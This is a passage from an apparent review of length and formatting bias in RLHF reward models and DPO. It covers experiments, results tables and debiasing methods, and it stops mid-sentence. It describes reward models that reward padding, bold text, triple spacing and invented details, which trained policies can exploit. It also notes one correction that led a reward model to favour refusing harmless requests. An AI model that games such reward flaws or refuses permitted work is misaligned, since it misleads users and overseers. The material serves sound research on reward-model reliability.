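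*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports similar amplification for other features. In one experiment, reinforcement learning doubled the length of summaries, although the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In another, on helpfulness data, the share of answers with lists rose to roughly 50%. Lists appeared in only about 8% of the training answers, and about equally often in preferred and rejected ones. Training can therefore amplify a feature even without a visible skew toward it in the data. The policy can move to answers unlike any the raters saw, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Averaging five reward models did not prevent the amplification, because they extrapolated in the same direction.

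In the same work, training with a reward for factual accuracy quickly made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers. A shorter summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong, so even in 2023 the direction of the length effect depended on what the labels measured.

### Length growth under DPO

DPO trains no separate reward model, but it also lengthens answers. Singhal and colleagues observed this effect, and *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) addresses it. The preference data is one cause, since DPO learns from preference labels just as a reward model does. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2025), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues examined four preference datasets and found that preferred answers were between 13% and 36% longer than rejected ones.

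The form of DPO's reward adds to the effect. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm in the implicit reward becomes a sum:

β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = β Σ ln(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)),

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the text before it. Suppose training raises each term of the sum by 0.01. A 100-token answer then gains β × 1 and a 300-token answer gains β × 3. The loss depends only on the totals, so a long chosen answer lets training widen the gap with a smaller change to each token. A long rejected answer pulls just as hard the other way, but chosen answers are longer on average. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and a modified version of the method shortened answers by 10–40% while improving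 performance.

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so if the policy began to write answers longer than any in the data, no rater or reward model would catch the problem.

### Newer reward models that penalise verbosity

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether length can outweigh correctness. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers selected one right solution and one wrong one, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same language model then rewrote the right solution to be at least two to three times longer while keeping the answer the same. These verbose versions averaged 477 words. The table gives the share of problems on which each reward model scored the right solution above the wrong one:

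| Reward model | Right solution is concise | Right solution is verbose | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, an older model, did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% accuracy when the correct solution was verbose reflects a preference for length, not skill at maths. The four newer models distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones, but did so less accurately when the correct one was verbose. Even then, they scored the correct solution higher more often than not, though the AllenAI model did so only 56% of the time.

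Some penalty for padding is reasonable. GPT-4, used as a rater, also marked down answers that Hu and colleagues had lengthened by repetition, and a grade-school problem rarely needs 477 words. Ranking a wrong solution above a padded correct one is harder to defend. Part of the drop could still be legitimate, since a small language model told to expand a solution may also add mistakes or confusing explanations.

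Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data. The developers of the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and the AllenAI model both curated their preference data to remove the bias toward verbose answers, and at Skywork people and AI systems did this together. Fein and colleagues argue that such efforts can overcorrect and create a bias in the opposite direction.

The results are consistent with this explanation. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but start from different language models, and all three lost accuracy on verbose solutions. Skywork-Llama-8B and the AllenAI model both start from Llama 3.1 8B, but the AllenAI model lost more than three times as much accuracy, so the base model alone can't explain the size of the penalty. A direct test would be to train the same reward model on the data before and after curation, but Fein and colleagues did not do this. Comparing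 these models with DeBERTa is a poor substitute because DeBERTa also differs in age, architecture and ability.

### Why the same reward models favour length elsewhere

The penalty on GSM8K does not mean that newer reward models generally prefer short answers. Fein and colleagues also measured the correlation between reward and length on unedited answers. These came from RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected answers on safety, reasoning and chat, and from AlpacaEval and GSM8K, where a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt.

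| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all prompts together | AlpacaEval, within each prompt | GSM8K, within each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

All three Skywork models gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers on AlpacaEval and RewardBench 2. Even on GSM8K, ordinary differences in length were almost unrelated to the newer models' scores. The length penalty appeared only when a language model was used to lengthen a solution.

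Some of the large correlations between length and reward on RewardBench 2 come from pooling prompts. Suppose that answers of 50 and 100 words to one prompt earn rewards of 2 and 1, and that answers of 400 and 450 words to another earn 6 and 5. The longer answer scores lower on both prompts, but the rank correlation between length and reward over all four answers is 0.6. Such a correlation is a poor guide to the effect on training, because best-of-N and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt.

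Pooling cannot explain the positive correlations within AlpacaEval prompts. Those could arise because extra length is mostly useful detail in some sets of answers and mostly padding in others. For example, a reward model might add 2 points for every 100 words of useful detail and subtract 1 point for every 100 words of padding. It would score longer answers to an open-ended question higher if the answers differed mainly in detail. The same model would lower the reward of a finished maths solution by 3 points if someone added 300 words of padding. This explanation would fit the Skywork results, but so would a reward that rises with length up to a point and then falls. No experiment here separated detail from padding.

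Lamparth and colleagues make the general point with a formula. Let Φ be a list of measured features, such as length and politeness, and let R̃ be the learned reward. They define the reward's reliance on those features as

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[ΦR̃],

where both averages run over some set of test answers. These are the coefficients of the best linear prediction of the reward from the features. Changing the test answers changes the averages and so can change g, even its sign, without any change to the reward model. A statement that a reward model "has a length bias" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the answers.

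The same caution applies to comparisons over time. Singhal and colleagues also measured correlations within prompts, and their values of 0.55 to 0.72 are far above those of the newer models. But DeBERTa, which clearly favours length, reaches only 0.168 on AlpacaEval, so much of the difference may come from the answers tested. Not all controlled tests show a penalty, either. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that preference models favoured answers with artificially exaggerated features in more than 60% of cases. The five features were length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

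### Lists, bold text, exclamation marks and emoji

Formatting is easier than length to change without touching the content. Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a formatting feature, removed it, and compared the two versions, with 200 pairs for each feature. The table shows how often the version with the feature won, so an unbiased rater would score about 50%:

| Rater or reward model | Bold | Lists | Exclamation marks | Emoji |
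|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 80.5% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 34.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 28.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 38.0% | 28.0% |

All four reward models favoured bold text, but they differed on emoji and exclamation marks. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of quality separately, was nearly neutral on lists. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further to reduce other biases, favoured lists more strongly than the original.

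Very little data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 pairs, after removing every answer that contained bold text or lists. A reward model trained on these pairs chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs whose answers differed only in that the preferred one had a list. Adding 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, raised the rate to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate at which the model chose the bold version from 57.5% to 88%. The added pairs resemble the easy examples that Singhal and colleagues identified, because formatting alone predicts the label perfectly.

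Policies trained against these reward models used more lists and bold text. With DPO, this happened even when the reward model was trained on the filtered data. Methods that score fresh answers during training, including PPO and a repeated form of DPO, amplified the formatting more than single-round DPO did. Repeated DPO reached about the same level after 20,000 prompts as single-round DPO did after 60,000.

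Whether a preference for lists counts as a bias depends on the question. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measured formatting preferences in the Skywork-Llama-8B model from the GSM8K test. They had language models make minimal edits that added or removed each feature, and averaged the change in reward:

| Feature | Mixed prompts | Requests for how-to guides |
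|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 2.30 corresponds to a 91% preference and 0.02 to a nearly even split. A numbered list makes a procedure easier to follow, so the reward for lists in how-to guides may be justified. Averaging over all prompts would have hidden this reward.

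Correlations can mislead about formatting, as they can about length. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) divided the original RewardBench by whether the correct answer had more or less of a feature than the incorrect one. The reward model FsfairX was right 93.2% of the time when the correct answer had more paragraphs and 75.6% when it had fewer. It was right 90.8% of the time when the correct answer had more exclamation marks and 71.1% when it had fewer, which suggests that it rewards them. But in Zhang and colleagues' test, FsfairX scored the version with exclamation marks higher in only 28.5% of pairs. The most likely explanation is that exclamation marks in RewardBench accompany some other feature that FsfairX rewards.

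Style also includes habits of phrasing that counting symbols can't detect. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under each of ten language models, relative to the other nine. All five of their reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that were relatively more probable under Qwen 2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The average strength of the correlation across all ten language models was only about 0.1. These correlations come from ordinary answers, so they may partly reflect real differences in quality.

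### When the wrong answer has the better style

RM-Bench is a benchmark that sets style against correctness. In its Easy split the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal split the styles match, and in the Hard split the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. Shinoda and colleagues report the accuracy of three reward models:

| Reward model | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard |
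|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 2 billion | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX | 8 billion | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| INF | 70 billion | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

On the Hard split, none of the three reward models did much better than chance. The largest was more accurate on every split, but the gap between Easy and Hard was about 40 points for all three. Greater size seems to have made the models better at recognising correct answers without making them less sensitive to style.

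A reward model can score well on an ordinary benchmark and still have this weakness. INF ranked first on the original RewardBench and got 96.6% of Shinoda and colleagues' test pairs right. It was almost as accurate when the correct answer was shorter (95.7%) as when it was longer (96.7%). RM-Bench is harder because its answers differ more subtly in content, so style can more easily determine which answer scores higher.

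### An automated search for rewarded flaws

All these tests begin with a feature that researchers already suspect. Wang and colleagues built a system to search for features that nobody has suspected yet. A language model reads answers on a topic along with their rewards, and proposes features that might raise the reward. Other language models edit answers to add or remove each feature. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better. The system keeps the features that come closest to raising the reward while making the answer worse in the judge's view, generates variations on them, and repeats the process.

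This search used Skywork-Llama-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 ranking, and prompts on 20 topics. It produced 17 candidate biases in seven of the topics. On new prompts, the reward model favored ten of these and the judge disfavored them, both to a statistically significant degree.

The oddest preference was for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search found it by accident, after one sampled answer contained a typo. Typos and repeated words lowered the reward, but extra spacing raised it. In the search data, triple spacing added 0.41 to the reward on average, while the judge preferred it in only 3% of comparisons. Triple spacing makes text harder to read, so this reward model does not simply reward readability.

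More seriously, when questions were about events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers that included an unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues then had language models add specific invented details about the event. The reward rose by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred those answers only 15.6% of the time.

The judge's preferences do not always match people's. One of the ten confirmed biases was suggesting a mental health professional to a user whose belief in a conspiracy theory was causing distress, which many readers would consider good advice. Wang and colleagues removed candidate biases that they thought people would not mind, but this relies on their own judgement. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses human preferences instead. It keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model's scores conflict with a human choice and edits in both directions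 change the reward as predicted.

Wang and colleagues also point out that a chatbot may never learn some of these habits. If it almost never writes triple spaces, the optimiser has few examples to reinforce. Invented details are a more realistic danger because language models already produce them.

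## Methods for removing length and style bias

A correction for length bias has to stop rewarding padding while still rewarding useful detail, which also makes answers longer. Most methods instead treat the whole relationship between length and reward as bias, which risks overcorrection. Developers can apply a correction to the preference data, the training of the reward model, the loss that trains the policy, or a finished reward model. Evaluations need a correction too, because the AI raters that judge the chatbots also favour longer answers.

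### Length-controlled win rates

Researchers mostly compare these methods by their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. A regression separates the influence of length from the rest, much as LMSYS did for votes on Chatbot Arena. In simplified form,

P(model beats reference) = σ(m + l + p),

where m depends on the strengths of the two models, l on the difference in length between their answers, and p on the prompt. Setting l to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate. If the log odds of a win are 0.5 and length contributes 0.3 of that, the adjustment lowers the win rate from 62% to 55%.

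Fein and colleagues point out that the regression learns its length adjustment across all prompts together, although length may matter more on some prompts than on others. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which changing only the requested answer length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, so a gain of a point or two on this measure is weak evidence of better answers. The regression also adjusts only for length, so a policy could still gain from more bold text or a more confident tone. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough measurements of other features to rule this out.

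### Balancing and adding preference pairs

The simplest correction to the data is length balancing, which resamples the training pairs until the longer answer wins half of them. A reward model whose only input was which answer is longer would then do best by scoring both the same, because the log-odds of the longer answer winning are ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0.

Singhal and colleagues tried this on their three datasets. Lamparth and colleagues collect the results:

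| Dataset | Correlation of reward with length, before | After balancing | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | −8.9 |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | −8.1 |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | −6.9 |

If raters favour length, a reward model that stops using length will agree with them less often, even if it judges everything else equally well, so a fall in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a loss of quality. But on WebGPT accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests that balancing left the reward model with almost no usable signal. On RLCD the reward model lost accuracy but its scores still correlated with length. Policies trained on the balanced data won 57% of simulated comparisons with ordinary PPO on Stack, but only 44% on RLCD.

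*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo et al., 2025) repeated the experiment on WebGPT with a different language model, Vicuna-7B. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's answers averaged 198 tokens. Training against an ordinary reward model raised this to 261, and training against one built from balanced data cut it to 125. When GPT-4o compared the two trained policies, the one from balanced data won 25% of the time and lost 45%. Some of this deficit may come from length bias in GPT-4o, since the other policy's answers were about twice as long and the researchers did not control for length. Still, the correction probably did more than remove the reward model's bias, because it made answers much shorter than they were before training.

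Instead of resampling, developers can add counterfactual pairs, in which an edit changes only one property of an answer. Kim and colleagues used such pairs in 2026 to train a reward model, which they then used to train a policy with PPO. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the policy's length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% with the ordinary reward model, and its answers were shorter. The result comes from one 3-billion-parameter language model. The accompanying test of the reward model could not reveal overcorrection, because it used only pairs in which raters had preferred the shorter answer, and a reward model that always picked the shorter answer would score 100%.

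RRM, another augmentation method, also addresses formatting. It pairs prompts with answers written for other prompts. These off-topic answers should lose however long or well formatted they are, so features unrelated to the prompt become less useful for predicting the label. DPO with this reward model raised the length-controlled win rate from 33.5% to 52.5%, again with shorter answers. However, the reward model's score on the reasoning part of RewardBench fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

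Changing the training data can also remove behaviour that developers want to keep. Patterning, a method from 2026, gives less weight to training pairs that seem to make a reward model rely on style, as measured on RM-Bench. In one test, it lowered accuracy on the easy split of a safety category by 44 points. Its developers traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. With less weight on those pairs, the reward model started to favour refusals of harmless requests.

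### Separating length from quality during training

A reward model can learn from skewed data and still keep length apart from quality. ODIN, a method from 2024, does this with two output layers, or heads, on the same language model. Bu and colleagues use a similar design and train both heads to predict the raters' choices while also minimising

|ρ(r_quality, L)| − ρ(r_length, L),

where L is the number of tokens and ρ is the Pearson correlation over a batch of answers. The first term pushes the correlation between the quality score and length towards zero, and the second pushes the length score to follow length as closely as possible. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads orthogonal. After training, ODIN discards the length head, and the policy sees only the quality score.

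Shen and colleagues used a separate small model for the same purpose in 2023. During training, they added its reward to the main model's so that the small model would account for the effect of length. They then dropped the small model before PPO. They called this a product of experts, since adding two rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies the odds implied by each. In the results summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, human judges preferred the corrected policy 57.5% of the time and GPT-4 did so 59.6% of the time, with ties counted as half. The corrected policy's answers were shorter in all six configurations tested.

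The evidence on ODIN is mixed. In its developers' tests, ODIN policies outscored ordinary ones at the same answer length. When Bu and colleagues reimplemented it, the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 31%, but they compared the policies after the same number of training steps, when their answers differed in length. Kim and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% for ODIN and 19.0% for the ordinary policy. Their ODIN policy also scored below its 17.0% from before reinforcement learning, so the training run itself may have failed.

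A zero Pearson correlation leaves room for other kinds of dependence on length. If the reward rises up to 200 tokens and then falls just as steeply, the correlation over a symmetric range of lengths is zero, yet length still affects every score. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore estimate the shape of the curve first. They train an ordinary reward model, then a small neural network f that predicts its rewards from length alone. The reward model then trains further on

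|ρ(r, f(L))| + preference loss.

Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that f can track the reward model as it changes. In the experiments, the fitted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and more slowly from 100 to 200, with no clear trend beyond that.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, the correction lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 71.2% on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer, and raised it from 58.7% to 67.4% where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%. Zhao and colleagues regard the more even accuracy as a sign of success. That view assumes that length carries no information about quality, though they concede that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers.

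The effect on selected answers is better evidence. With best-of-8 selection, the length-controlled win rate rose from 70.3% to 72.8% and the average answer shrank from 170 tokens to 146. ODIN cut answers further, to 123 tokens, but its win rate reached only 71.6%. With DPO, the gain was about two points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for a smaller one. The conference version of the paper (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also reports better length-controlled win rates and less verbosity. According to Lamparth and colleagues, that version shows gains in all seven settings tested, with preference accuracy changing by less than one point.

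Bu and colleagues argue that these methods share a mistake, because they suppress length equally on every prompt. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a hard subject may want more text than someone who asks which compound makes garlic taste hot. Their adaptive method keeps the length head and adds a third head that reads only the prompt x and sets how much length should count:

r(x, y) = r_quality(x, y) + w(x) × r_length(x, y).

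They compared four reward models on WebGPT, separating the pairs in which raters chose the longer answer from the rest:

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors where raters chose the longer answer | Errors on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The ordinary reward model got most of the other pairs wrong. Balancing and ODIN fixed many of those errors but introduced so many in the first group that overall accuracy fell. The adaptive model was more accurate overall than the ordinary one. The policy trained with it won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%, and its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy.

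This result comes from a single training run with GPT-4o as the judge, and the corrected policy with the longest answers did best, as one would expect from a judge that favors longer answers. The method also learns w(x) from the raters' choices, so if raters overvalue length on certain kinds of prompt, the third head will learn to do the same. In a separate check on Reddit questions, the adaptive model's reliance on length varied with the topic roughly as human ratings did, but those ratings may themselves be biased.

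### Length terms in the preference loss

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so its length corrections change the loss. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* introduced R-DPO, which starts from a reward with a length penalty, r − α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Inverting the formula for the optimal policy, as DPO does, then gives

r = β ln(π / π_ref) + α|y| + a term that depends only on the prompt.

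Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula, with y_w as the chosen answer and y_l as the rejected one, gives the loss

−ln σ(β ln(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β ln(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)).

The last term attributes part of each preference to length. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy and both logarithms are zero, so ordinary DPO starts by giving every chosen answer a 50% probability of being preferred. Suppose α is 0.005 and the chosen answer is 200 tokens longer. The length term is then 1, so the starting probability is σ(1), or 73%, which leaves less for the policy to learn from the pair. If the chosen answer is 200 tokens shorter, the starting probability is 27%, and the pair has a stronger effect on training.

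R-DPO shortens answers, but the shorter answers sometimes win fewer comparisons. On a summarisation task with β at 0.05, GPT-4 preferred the ordinary DPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries about 56% of the time. With R-DPO, the rate fell to about 45% and 44% at the two penalty strengths tested. R-DPO's developers described the decrease as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. The implicit reward also still varied with length under the penalty. In 11 of 12 settings, length explained between 19% and 37% of the variation in that reward on answers sampled from the trained policies. In theory, R-DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a fixed length penalty, which in one experiment made a model more overconfident.

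SimPO, another variant of DPO, divides by length instead of subtracting a penalty. Its reward is

(β / |y|) × ln π(y | x),

so it uses the average log probability per token, where DPO uses a sum. If training raises the log probability of every token by 0.01, SimPO's reward grows by 0.01β however long the answer is. SimPO also drops the reference policy, so its loss has no term that measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. Because it changes several parts of DPO together, its published results do not isolate the benefit of the length correction.

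### Subtracting a length trend from finished scores

All the methods so far require training. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing reward model without changing the model. They assume that each reward is the sum of two parts,

r(x) = r*(x) + b(L(x)),

where r* is the reward the answer deserves and b depends only on its length. They also assume that r* has no relationship with length on average. If so, any trend in the rewards as length increases must come from b, and subtracting the trend recovers r* up to a constant.

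The method, called LOWESS, estimates the trend by local regression:

1. For each answer, take the fraction of all scored answers that are closest to it in length, for example a third.
2. Weight each of these by (1 − (d / d_max)³)³, where d is its difference in length from the answer and d_max is the largest such difference in the group.
3. Fit a weighted straight line to their rewards and read off its value at the answer's length.
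4. Repeat the fit a few times, giving less weight to answers whose rewards lie far from the line.
5. Subtract the final value from the answer's reward.

The local lines join into a curve, so the trend need not be straight. Calibrating 300,000 rewards takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

An invented example, with a single straight line fitted to five answers, shows the effect. The answers average 300 words and a reward of 2.2. The least-squares slope is 400 / 100,000 = 0.004 per word, or 0.4 per 100 words, so the fitted trend is 2.2 + 0.004 × (length − 300).

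| Answer | Words | Reward | Rank before | Fitted trend | Reward minus trend | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.3 | 5 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 4 |
| B | 200 | 2.4 | 3 | 1.8 | +0.6 | 1 |
| C | 300 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.2 | −0.7 | 5 |
| D | 400 | 2.6 | 2 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 3 |
| E | 500 | 3.2 | 1 | 3.0 | +0.2 | 2 |

The longest answer, E, ranks first before the correction. Afterwards B ranks first, because its reward is unusually high for its length. Ranking B first assumes that length and quality are unrelated. If half of the trend reflects useful detail, only the other half should be subtracted, and E stays first with 1.7 to B's 1.5. Huang and colleagues allow for this with an adjustable constant, γ, which multiplies the trend before it is subtracted.

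Across 33 reward models, the method reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length on RewardBench from 0.293 to 0.023 and raised the average score by 2.93 points. Part of that gain comes from the benchmark itself. The shorter answer is correct 60% of the time in RewardBench, and 90% of the time in its Chat Hard part, so any correction that favours short answers will tend to score well. The average score was highest with γ at 1.4, a setting that subtracts more than the whole estimated trend.

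A second experiment used the calibrated rewards to choose training pairs for DPO. For each of about 60,000 prompts, the reward model scored five answers, and the best and worst became a pair. Huang and colleagues did this with two chatbots and two reward models:

| Chatbot and reward model | Length-controlled win rate, original rewards | Calibrated rewards | Average characters, original | Calibrated |
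|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

These gains are too large to be explained by the win rate's imperfect control for length. A much cruder method, subtracting 0.001 per character from each reward, achieved most of them, reaching 48.4% in the second row and 67.5% in the third. However, the right penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. The same penalty had almost no effect on most reward models derived from DPO, whose scores cover a much wider range.

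Local regression can also correct for formatting. Correcting for the number of headers, lists and bold passages instead of length raised the average RewardBench score by 1.86 points. Correcting for both raised it by 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone, perhaps because the two features overlap. Correcting for verbosity does not necessarily remove formatting bias. ArmoRM's developers subtracted a multiple of a predicted verbosity score from each of its component scores, according to Lamparth and colleagues, but the model still strongly favoured bold text in Zhang and colleagues' test.

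### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues change a finished reward model's internal activations instead of its scores. Just before the output layer, the model represents each answer as a list of numbers, the vector h. Fein and colleagues averaged h over verbose correct solutions to GSM8K problems, did the same for concise correct solutions, and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to unit length, this difference is a direction p that separates verbose answers from concise ones. The correction removes the part of h that lies along it:

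h_new = h − (p · h) p.

If the output layer is linear with weights w, the reward changes by −(p · h)(p · w). Here p · h measures how far the answer lies in the verbose direction, and p · w measures how much the output layer rewards that direction. If the reward model penalises verbosity, p · w is negative, so the correction raises the scores of verbose answers. The same procedure can therefore correct a bias for or against verbosity. Fein and colleagues also applied it to the penalty on hedges.

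In Fein and colleagues' GSM8K test, the projection narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose solutions, both for DeBERTa, which favours length, and for the newer reward models, which penalise it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They count this as no meaningful loss, but they would have said the same of any drop smaller than five points, roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

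The correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for the AllenAI model. Undoing a penalty on verbosity is expected to raise this correlation, so the rise does not by itself mean that the method made the AllenAI model's bias worse.

A single direction does not capture every bias. After Fein and colleagues removed one direction, a linear classifier could hardly distinguish verbose solutions from concise ones in the AllenAI model's activations, but it still could in the smallest Skywork model's (AUROC 0.77). They also consider the preference for phrasing typical of particular language models too entangled with content to correct this way.

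### The best-of-64 re-test

Lamparth and colleagues compared calibration and projection in a setting closer to actual use. They used each of five reward models to select the highest-scoring of 64 answers to the same prompt, before and after correction. They estimated the corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on separate sets of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval and 807 from GSM8K. For AlpacaEval, they built a new projection direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt.

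On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled, which is the measure it was designed for. Within prompts, however, the average absolute correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

Best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so it is affected only by how reward varies with length within a prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, both with a reward of 1, and another has answers of 500 and 600 words, both with a reward of 3. Length has no effect on reward within either prompt. But a line fitted to all four answers rises by about 0.47 for every 100 words, because the second prompt has both longer answers and higher rewards. Subtracting that line puts the longer answer 0.47 below the shorter one on each prompt. The correction therefore introduces a bias against length,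 and best-of-N will pick the shorter answer on both prompts.

The AlpacaEval results show this pattern. The win rates are length-controlled and compare the answers picked after correction with those picked before, so 50% means no change:

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | Calibration | Projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
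| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |

Calibration turned three positive correlations negative and strengthened the one that was already negative. It helped most with DeBERTa, which had the strongest preference for length before calibration. This may explain why Huang and colleagues got such good results from DPO, which also compares answers to the same prompt. They used older reward models that they had singled out for severe length bias, so there was a large bias to remove by subtracting a pooled trend. The newer reward models depend much less on length within a prompt, and the same subtraction overcorrects.

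On GSM8K, calibration erred in the opposite direction, leaving all five reward models with a positive correlation between length and reward within prompts. The average absolute correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096. The change of sign may arise because harder problems tend to need longer solutions and produce more wrong ones. Reward could therefore fall with length across the pooled data, and subtracting that downward trend would favor longer answers. Average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because the AllenAI model dropped from 71.5% to 67.9%.

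Projection did better on both sets of prompts. On AlpacaEval, it moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models, to an average of 0.035, and improved the win rate for four of them. On GSM8K, the average correlation fell to 0.007 and average accuracy rose to 62.8%. Nearly all of that rise came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy went from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models changed by 0.2 percentage points or less.

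The method clearly failed only with the AllenAI model on AlpacaEval. The correlation with length fell almost to zero, but the answers selected after correction won only 46.2% of comparisons with those selected before. The longest and shortest answers to a prompt also differ in how much they explain, so the direction that separates them may reflect quality as well as length. The win rate is also imperfectly controlled for length, which may account for part of the deficit because the correction changes which lengths the reward model selects.

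Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both the paper that introduced projection and the one that reports the re-test, so the comparison was not independent. They ran calibration at its default settings, with γ fixed at 1. With a smaller γ, calibration might have overshot less on the newer reward models.

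## How reward models score hedged and confident answers

Correcting a reward model for length does not necessarily change how it scores confidence, because two answers of the same length can give the same information and differ only in how sure they sound. Tests published between 2024 and 2026 found that reward models usually score a hedged answer below an unhedged one, whether the answer is right or wrong.

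### The ranking a capable reward model should give

A hedge should help a wrong answer and hurt a right one. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model with some ability on a task should rank answers in this order:

r(right, plain) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, plain).

The best answer to the Suez Canal question states plainly that the canal opened in 1869. The second best gives 1869 with a hedge, the third gives 1859 with a hedge, and the worst states plainly that the canal opened in 1859.

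Fein and colleagues state this order without deriving it, but the capital-city game that Zhou and colleagues designed offers some support. Players who saw only the opening words of an answer relied on 86.3% of plain statements and 9.5% of hedges. With one point gained or lost for each answer they relied on, the average value of each kind of answer to a player is:

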